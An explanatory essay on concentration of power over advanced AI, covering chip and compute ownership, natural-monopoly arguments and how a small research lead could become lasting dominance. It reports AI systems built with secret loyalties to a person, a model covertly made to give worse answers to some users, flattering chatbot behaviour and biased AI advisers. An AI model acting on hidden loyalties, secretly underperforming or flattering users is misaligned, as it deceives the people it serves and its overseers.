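# Preventing concentration of power over advanced AI: platforms, states, access and economic opportunity

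## What concentrated power over AI means, and who holds AI today

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide who may use AI systems, what those systems will do and who receives the gains from them. The same people need not make all these decisions. A company that rents out data centres decides which customers may run AI there, while the developer of an AI model decides which requests the model will refuse. Shareholders, employees, customers and tax authorities divide the gains.

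The main reason for concern is that leading developers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Until now, large undertakings have needed large workforces, and workers can refuse, leak or resign. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. A group that controlled AGI could get as much done with the cooperation of only a handful of people.

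### Companies, countries and insiders

Power over AI can concentrate among companies, among countries, or among the people inside one institution, and concentration can fall at one of these levels while rising at another. Suppose a government merges four private developers into a national project to catch up with a foreign rival. If the project succeeds, two countries share a lead that one country held before, but at home one developer has replaced four, and a few officials hold the power that four sets of managers and shareholders used to hold. Or suppose fifty firms compete hard to sell AI services, and each replaces most of its staff with AI systems that obey the chief executive. The market is as open as before, but one person in each firm can now do what used to take the cooperation of thousands. 80,000 Hours warns that one remedy, closer government oversight of AI companies, could make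 it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

A country's firms may also do their AI work abroad, and foreign firms may do theirs within its borders. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) count the positions that countries hold in the making of AI. Firms headquartered in Switzerland hold nine, but only one of those activities takes place in the country. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its work gives a government control by itself. Government support does not by itself give a state control of "sovereign AI" either, the chip maker Nvidia's term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support. Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that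 tracks the growth of AI, but companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

### Extreme concentration and the routes to it

Researchers who write about extreme power concentration mean something much worse than the familiar problem of a dominant company. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an actor has power when it can secure the outcomes it favours even against resistance. They define concentration as extreme when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the resulting order is so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This definition excludes a company that has by far the best AI but sells it to everyone on fair terms, because the company has gained power without disempowering the majority. It also excludes a dictatorship that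 collapses when the dictator dies, since its power wasn't lastingly entrenched.

The world is far from that. 80,000 Hours points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Its profile describes three ways AI could concentrate power to that degree.

One route to concentrated power is the seizure of institutions. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials, but a small group that controlled military AI could do without them. The group might gain that control by hacking the systems, or because someone trained them to obey a head of state rather than the law. It might also use secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Even a successful coup would not give the plotters an extreme concentration of power, since no single government makes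 all the important decisions today.

Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone breaking a law. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and content, because citizens do the work and pay the taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead, that reason would weaken, and officials might attend mainly to the companies even if elections continued. A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI could also grow faster than everyone else until it held nearly all the world's resources. 80,000 Hours calls these economic routes "quite speculative".

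The remaining route is to interfere with what people know. Most people would lose from extreme concentration of power and so have reason to organise against it, which gives anyone gathering power a motive to keep them confused. They could keep AI capabilities secret, use personalised lobbying, or offer AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them. Rapid change could also confuse people without anyone intending it. This route is the least studied, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it would be enough on its own. But it could make the others easier, because a public that cannot follow events is slow to stop a coup or a monopoly.

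There are serious reasons to think none of this will happen. Automating AI research may speed it up only a little, which would let developers who are behind catch up. Competition may give everyone access to similar systems. Voters, courts and existing power-holders may react in time. 80,000 Hours grants all of these points and still ranks the problem among the world's most pressing. Much of the dispute is about future capabilities, but some of it is about how concentrated the industry already is.

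### The layers of production

AI production has several layers, each of which depends on the one below. The bottom layer consists of specialised chips. Companies install hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, and the resulting computing capacity is called compute. Developers use compute to train and run models, and other firms build applications on the models. Liu and Turobov divide the chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements. They find that national policies tend to name the visible end products, such as language models, and leave out materials, packaging and networking hardware.

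Some firms own several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications. OpenAI and Anthropic train leading models but rent nearly all the compute they use.

A common measure of concentration within a layer is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

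The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, measured in percentage points. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one firm has 70% and three others have 10% each, the index rises to 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000, the score for a monopoly, by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about 1.9 in the second.

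The chip layer scores very high. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, which contributes 6,889 points before counting its rivals. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, which is worth about 8,100 points on its own. These figures describe the present and don't establish whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could.

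### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they build data centres on the largest scale. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds of the total to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates, since subtracting Meta's share of roughly 10% from the 71% leaves those three with about 60% at most.

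Chip makers rarely disclose who bought what, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from financial data. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, using reported revenue and typical prices. It then converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Assigning chips to owners is harder. Nvidia has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one contributes. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI spending boom, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13%.

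The results are rough. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. Peak speed is an imperfect measure of useful work, and a chip can take weeks or months to start operating after it is sold. Nearly a quarter of the world's compute belongs to owners outside both the five hyperscalers and China, including smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and Epoch has no full breakdown of this share. The main finding is more reliable than the individual numbers because it rests partly on Nvidia's own statements about its customers.

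### Who uses it

Epoch AI counts rented chips as owned by the cloud company, not the developer using them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates chip use by five leading developers at the end of 2025. The last two columns below give a concentration index based on these estimates.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share among the five | Share squared |
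|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squared percentage shares add up to about 2,220, close to the 2,000 for five equal firms. No developer stood far ahead in compute, and the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have led.

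That calculation leaves out compute used by anyone other than the five. Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes three months, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five therefore used 38% of working compute. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share is just over half. Other compute goes to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, to smaller developers, and to open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify.

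Measured against 16 million, the five developers contribute about 325 points to the index. The true figure is higher, since Google and Meta also run large advertising systems, but it is probably still well below the figure for owners. Among owners, Google's quarter and an even split of the other 46% among the remaining four hyperscalers would already give about 1,150. On these rough numbers, concentration is highest in chip manufacturing and falls at each step towards the people who train and run models.

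However, the index does not measure how much firms depend on one another. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and Google is also a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's AI division is another competitor. A compute supplier can raise its price or decline to renew a contract, but the customer decides what to train and whom to serve. The supplier's power depends on the customer's alternatives, and OpenAI has been adding to its own, with contracts at Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

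The use of computing power may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year while the world's has tripled. In a deliberately naive projection, Epoch assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep outgrowing the total at that rate. They would then reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that the pace can last so long, because once the two companies had absorbed the spare capacity, annual investment of about $1 trillion would have to more than double every year to sustain it.

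Comparable shares for applications are harder to find, but revenue is a rough indicator. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Which countries have it

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has taken in 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. It announced these estimates in October 2026 and updated the database behind them on 12 November. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI could use customs records to trace where the chips went next. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) noted in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, because export controls and reliance on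 weaker chips lower the average power per chip.

China's 10% here and its 5% in the ownership figures measure different things. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share from just over 5% to above 8%. Even with the upper estimate added, all Chinese companies together would own about half as much computing power as Google.

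Epoch AI notes that neither estimate captures Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which American export controls generally permit. A customer in Shanghai may therefore be using chips in Malaysia or Texas. The locations of the largest sites are still consistent with the import figures. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China.

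Recent sales also hint that compute is becoming less concentrated by company but more concentrated by country. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said customers other than the hyperscalers had led its growth, and the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue slipped to just over half. Over the following months, the American share of new compute rose. One quarter of one supplier's sales is thin evidence of a trend, but compute can spread to more buyers without spreading to more countries.

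### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks, including the centralisation of power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democratic norms.

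The panel estimated an 18% chance that centralisation of power would cause catastrophic harm if governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Safeguards lowered the estimate more for competitive dynamics, the risk that rivals rush unsafe systems to market, from 17% to 7%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits. When all the participants picked their three greatest worries, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

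The 18% covers more than extreme power concentration. The category that experts rated also includes unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, and the outcomes counted include a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than permanent rule by a few. The panel may also lean towards high estimates, because some members volunteered and specialists in a danger tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as a summary of belief and report sharp disagreement over the worst outcomes. The percentage is less useful than the panel's view that ordinary safeguards would help less here than with competitive dynamics.

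Participants placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments. They assigned comparatively little to suppliers of compute and data, which they rated among the least vulnerable to those risks. But four of these suppliers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, own roughly 60% of the world's AI compute.

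## Whether the market for advanced AI tends towards a single provider

A few firms dominate chips and data centres, but that does not settle whether one company will sell most of the world's advanced AI models. Several developers sell comparable models today. They might keep competing for decades, as airlines have, or all but one might leave the market, as rival railways did on many routes. Economists who expect a single provider usually start from the theory of natural monopoly.

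### What makes a monopoly natural

Natural monopolies have what economists call subadditive costs, meaning that one supplier is cheaper than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that, however two firms divide the output,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

A single provider seems able to supply the market for AI models at a lower total cost than several could, because models cost a great deal to train and little to use. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion and each answer from the finished model costs a tenth of a cent. Two firms that each trained a model would together spend $1 billion more than one firm would, however they divided the customers.

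| Answers a year | One firm's cost | Two firms' cost | Extra cost of a second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 91% |
| 5 trillion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| 50 trillion | $51 billion | $52 billion | 2% |

The condition holds in every row, so by the strict definition this imaginary market is always a natural monopoly. But a second firm's prospects differ a lot between rows. A firm that nearly doubles the industry's costs will struggle to survive, while one that adds 2% can cover its costs by being slightly better at something customers care about.

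Natural monopoly also makes a price war harder to interpret. If two firms sell identical models, each undercuts the other to gain customers until the price barely covers the cost of producing an answer. Neither firm then recovers the billion dollars it spent up front, and eventually one of them leaves. Low prices and heavy losses can therefore precede a monopoly or accompany lasting competition.

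### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI developers enjoy very large economies of scale. A developer pays once to train a general model, less to adapt it to each use, and very little for each answer. Spending on compute to train leading models roughly tripled every year for a decade and a half.

As training runs become more expensive, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, enough to cover twenty training runs at $1 billion each. If the cost of a run triples every year while the surplus doubles, then after three years a run costs $27 billion and the surplus is $160 billion, enough for five runs. If the growth rates were reversed, the market would have room for more developers every year. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training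 costs or the surplus will grow faster.

Developers also have economies of scope, meaning that one product can serve many markets. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday, check code and give health advice, and each use helps pay for its training. A newcomer that wants to serve only hospitals must bear the whole cost of training a model or adapt someone else's.

User feedback may also favour a single provider, because conversations give a developer material for further training, which may improve the model and attract more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania emphasised this loop in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), because the first firm in a market gets recent, relevant data before anyone else. Korinek and Vipra give it less weight, since they don't regard user data as the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that the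 loop can even favour the firm that is behind, if each new batch of data helps much less than the one before. AI also lacks the network effect that helped Facebook, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Habit may matter more, because people who are used to one service are slow to try a rival.

Skilled researchers are scarce, and they prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and where other strong researchers already are. A newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. Universities need some of these researchers to train new ones, but are losing them to companies. In 2022, 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with 21% in 2004.

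The remaining worry is vertical integration, because a cloud company with its own models has a reason to overcharge rival developers or turn them away. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its position to stifle OpenAI, because it was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building competing models. This did not happen, and OpenAI has since found other suppliers. Integration can also benefit customers, who pay one profit margin instead of two.

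Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, base more of their argument on the lower layers of the industry, such as chips and cloud computing. Nearly all AI applications depend on a handful of firms at these layers, even though new applications appear every day. Three companies dominate cloud computing, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Firms at these layers can favour their own applications or sell services only in bundles. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore doubt that freely available models would solve the problem, since anyone who runs such a model still needs chips and usually a cloud provider.

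### From one leader to several

Korinek and Vipra had to rewrite their account of the market within about a year. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market with one leader. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, and at the end of that year it powered 69% of the generative AI market by spending, with 39% through OpenAI's own products and 30% through Microsoft's. Google DeepMind had 7%, and Anthropic was too small to list separately.

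By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI was still first, but only 37 points ahead of Google. The leaderboard uses the rating formula from chess, in which a lead of Δ points gives a probability of winning of 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), so people preferred OpenAI's answer to Google's about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still catch up.

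The lead among AI developers has kept changing. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, when only selected users could try it. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

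OpenAI's dominance in sales has faded as well. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI or passed it. OpenAI has a stronger position among consumers, with 900 million people using ChatGPT every week in February.

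The price of the best models has not fallen the way the price of a given level of ability has. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-4o, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $50 for the same amount of output, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The higher price means that customers will pay much more for the newest model, even when cheaper ones are nearly as good. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had market power, because Fable 5 is far more capable than GPT-4o and may cost much more to run.

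### The reply: followers catch up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training costs are high and running costs low, but compare training costs with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and estimates for GPT-5 reach $1 billion. Answering ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. These figures are close to the middle row of the table above, where a second firm adds 17% to total costs. Goldstein and Salib add that customers don't regard the models as interchangeable. Someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both, in which case no single firm can serve the whole market, however low its costs.

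Their central point is that a developer can match a leading model cheaply by waiting. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, the cost of matching it t years later is

$1 billion / 6^t

After six months, the follower would pay $1 billion divided by the square root of 6, or about $410 million. After a year it would pay $170 million, and after two years $28 million. Goldstein and Salib use an older estimate in which costs fall more slowly, halving every eight months. On that estimate, the follower would pay about $590 million after six months.

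Their main example fits the faster rate well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after spending over $100 million on training. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a better model, whose training run cost just over $5 million. If costs fall sixfold a year, a twentyfold saving should take 20 months, and it took 21. The $5 million excludes the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's published methods.

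A follower can also settle for a slightly weaker model, because ability rises slowly with compute, following a power law. If a model's error rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error rate only 12% higher, a difference most customers might not notice.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data gives AI developers less of an advantage than it did when the case for monopoly took shape, because training methods have changed. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them to predict more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems and virtual environments that can check the answers, which a large user base does not supply.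 Too much training on users' reactions can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again if AI has to learn physical trades by guiding people through the work.

Some people also defend a moderate amount of market power. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, showed that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them to improve but can still profit from what they invent. Patents rest on the same reasoning. If a developer can charge high prices for six months before followers catch up, it has a reason to pay for the next training run, and customers soon get a cheaper alternative. On this view, today's three or four leading developers may be close to the best number.

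### Testing the reply

Even so, $410 million is a lot of money, and by the time the follower has spent it, the leader has moved on. If spending on leading models keeps tripling every year, the leader's next run will cost about $1.75 billion, and the follower will have paid nearly a quarter of that for a model that is already six months old. A large or state-backed company can afford this, but most others can't. Six months is a short delay if progress continues at roughly its present speed, but it would be a long one if AI systems took over the research.

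The calculation also assumes that followers learn the leader's methods. A follower that learned none of them would pay the full $1 billion however long it waited, unless chip prices fell. If it learned enough for its efficiency to rise 2.5-fold a year, it would pay $630 million after six months and $400 million after a year. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers published their methods freely until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then became far more secretive. Methods still spread when researchers change jobs and when the makers of open-weight models publish their work, but those makers could stop publishing if it no longer served their interests.

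The shift from user data to training environments helps newcomers less than Goldstein and Salib suggest. Designing thousands of good problems and paying experts to check them costs the same whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion. The shift therefore replaces an advantage that came from having many users with a larger fixed cost, and the argument for natural monopoly starts from large fixed costs.

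The most serious gap in Goldstein and Salib's analysis, which they acknowledge, is that it covers only the market for models. They set aside chips, cloud computing and vertical integration on the grounds that these markets are older and the effects of integration are hard to predict. A follower may spend less on training but still needs chips for every answer. In their example, serving customers costs five times as much as the training run, and most of that money goes to chips and cloud computing, which they leave out. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the most likely winners because they can absorb years of losses on AI products and because growth in AI brings customers to their clouds whichever developer is ahead.

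Goldstein and Salib concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains that competing developers pass on. They are not convinced that one will, because high profits attract challengers there too. Google's own chips, for example, now compete with Nvidia's. The evidence favours them on the narrow question of whether the market for models tends towards a single provider. That market has grown less concentrated since 2023, even though rising training costs should have driven firms out. But developers could go on competing indefinitely while most of the profit, and much of the control, goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

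### What a bust might do

Some of today's competition also depends on investors who are willing to lose money. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that in a bust like that of the railways, dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

American railways began as many separate companies and came under the control of a few owners only after a series of crashes. The industry went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At the peak in the early 1870s, construction took up nearly 5% of national output, according to a history of the period in Fortune (2026). Many lines went bankrupt after the panic of 1873, and the banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate later reorganised some of them. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's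 track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

Some AI companies would enter a crash in a stronger financial position than others. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their investment out of profits from other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside capital. If that capital became unavailable, the companies that already own the data centres would be best placed to buy a struggling developer.

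Some large companies have gained the talent of smaller AI developers without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a comparable deal with the start-up Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals acquisitions by proxy and think the rising cost of leading models was an important reason for them.

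A crash might instead spread ownership more widely. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom with the fibre-optic bubble of the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply afterwards. He and Wheeler may both be right, but about different assets. A pension fund can own a data centre and rent it to anyone, which would help small developers. It has much less use for a team of AI researchers, who would probably go to another AI company. But cheap data centres would help newcomers for less time than cheap railways did, because chips become outdated within a few years, while track lasts for decades.

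### How market dominance becomes wider power

AI companies could be powerful even with low profit margins. Goldstein and Salib imagine that by 2045 competition has cut AI developers' margins to 1%. The four largest each take in $10 trillion a year, about fifteen times Walmart's revenue today, because they have automated some 6% of a much larger economy. Goldstein and Salib expect such companies to be immensely powerful even without any control over prices. Hospitals, banks and government departments would depend on them every day.

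Some of that power would come from influence over information. When people rely on an AI system to summarise the news or compare candidates, its developer's choices affect what millions of them learn. An AI system answers each person privately, so its bias can go unnoticed for longer than a newspaper's slant, which any reader can see. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that a few companies would combine this influence with the political power that great wealth brings.

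American railways show how companies can use that kind of wealth to gain political influence. A guest interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson credits the railways with creating modern political lobbying. They did favours for politicians, bankers and businessmen, whom they called their friends, and expected favours in return. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns that the power of today's hyperscalers could bring back the tainted democracy of that era. The comparison has limits, since politicians in the 1870s faced few rules on gifts and campaign money. But competition doesn't remove the danger, because rival companies can all lobby for the same weak rules.

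A provider can also decide whom to serve and how well. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before other companies, which gave them a head start on their competitors. Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only a small group of approved partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. There are good safety reasons for restricting a model this way, but it leaves a private company to decide who is trustworthy.

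That same release included a policy aimed at possible competitors. In the original system card, a technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective when users asked for help with developing leading language models, such as building systems for large-scale training or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, and users would not know that its help had been limited. Anthropic might alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training that made its answers worse (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

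Critics objected above all to the secrecy. A customer who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame their own work and keep paying. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to the imbalance of power. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, it should have stopped using its best model for its own AI development and let everyone else use it.

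Anthropic reversed the secret part of the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had chosen hidden ones to release the model quickly. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the company's own apps now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their software to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason by default.

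According to the card, Anthropic imposed the restriction because it does not want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the measures appear in the card under the heading "competitive use safeguards". The restriction serves both safety and commercial aims, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motivated it.

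Anthropic reversed course quickly partly because of competition, since angry researchers could take their work to OpenAI or Google. A sole provider would have had less to fear from them. But Anthropic gave up only the secrecy. Its customers still cannot use Fable 5 to build a rival to it, while its own staff can still use the underlying model to develop the next one.

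## How a small lead could become lasting dominance by one company or country

AI developers that fall behind the leader have usually caught up within months. That may change once AI systems can do most of the research that improves AI. Better AI would then do better research, which would produce still better AI, and progress could become extremely fast. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. A developer that began this process slightly before its rivals might reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every domain) while they still had only ordinary models.

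### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that the same lead of a few months would produce a much larger gap in capabilities if the leader were the first to build AI that can do AI research as well as people can. The leader would run many copies of that AI to speed up its research, and would advance much further than it used to in the few months its rivals needed to reach the same point.

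Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If the leader alone sped up tenfold, to 140 points a year, it would gain 35 points in the next three months, while the follower would gain 3.5 and reach the leader's starting score. The follower would then be 35 points behind, a distance that would take it two and a half years to cover at the old pace.

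Cotra expects a gap like this to matter because people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers using AI can exploit them, and armies and police forces may come to depend on it similarly. If one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, no other system could defend against it, and governments would have to buy protection against the company from the company itself. For this reason, Cotra wants AI trained to obey the law rather than its maker.

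### If the follower speeds up too

In this example, the follower continues at its old pace. That is unlikely, because it will build AI that can do research a few months after the leader does. The table shows how the gap changes under other assumptions. In every case, the follower starts 3.5 points behind and the leader immediately speeds up tenfold.

| Assumption | Gap after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
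|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 35 | 66.5 | 98 |
| The follower speeds up tenfold after three months | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| The follower also copies methods and speeds up twelvefold | 35 | 28 | 21 |
| Both speed up, and each one's pace then doubles every three months | 35 | 70 | 140 |
| Both speed up, but return to the old pace after gaining 70 points | 35 | 35 | 3.5 |

When the follower goes through the same stages as the leader after a fixed delay, a simple rule gives the gap:

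capability gap ≈ delay × current speed of progress

A lead lasts only as long as progress stays fast. If easy improvements run out, the follower reaches the same plateau three months later and the gap returns to its old size. Copying also closes the gap, but slowly. At twelvefold speed, the follower gains 28 points a year on the leader and needs 15 months to catch up.

A temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to do something irreversible. 80,000 Hours considers it possible for a developer to entrench its advantage if rivals started far enough behind or the initial boost was large enough. With a 35-point lead for six months, for instance, a company might buy most of the available chips or break into its rivals' systems. However, the index measures performance on tests, and nobody knows how many points ahead a company would need to be to do either.

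### How much AI research has sped up

The best evidence so far suggests that one leading developer, Anthropic, is progressing about twice as fast as before, far short of tenfold. This evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

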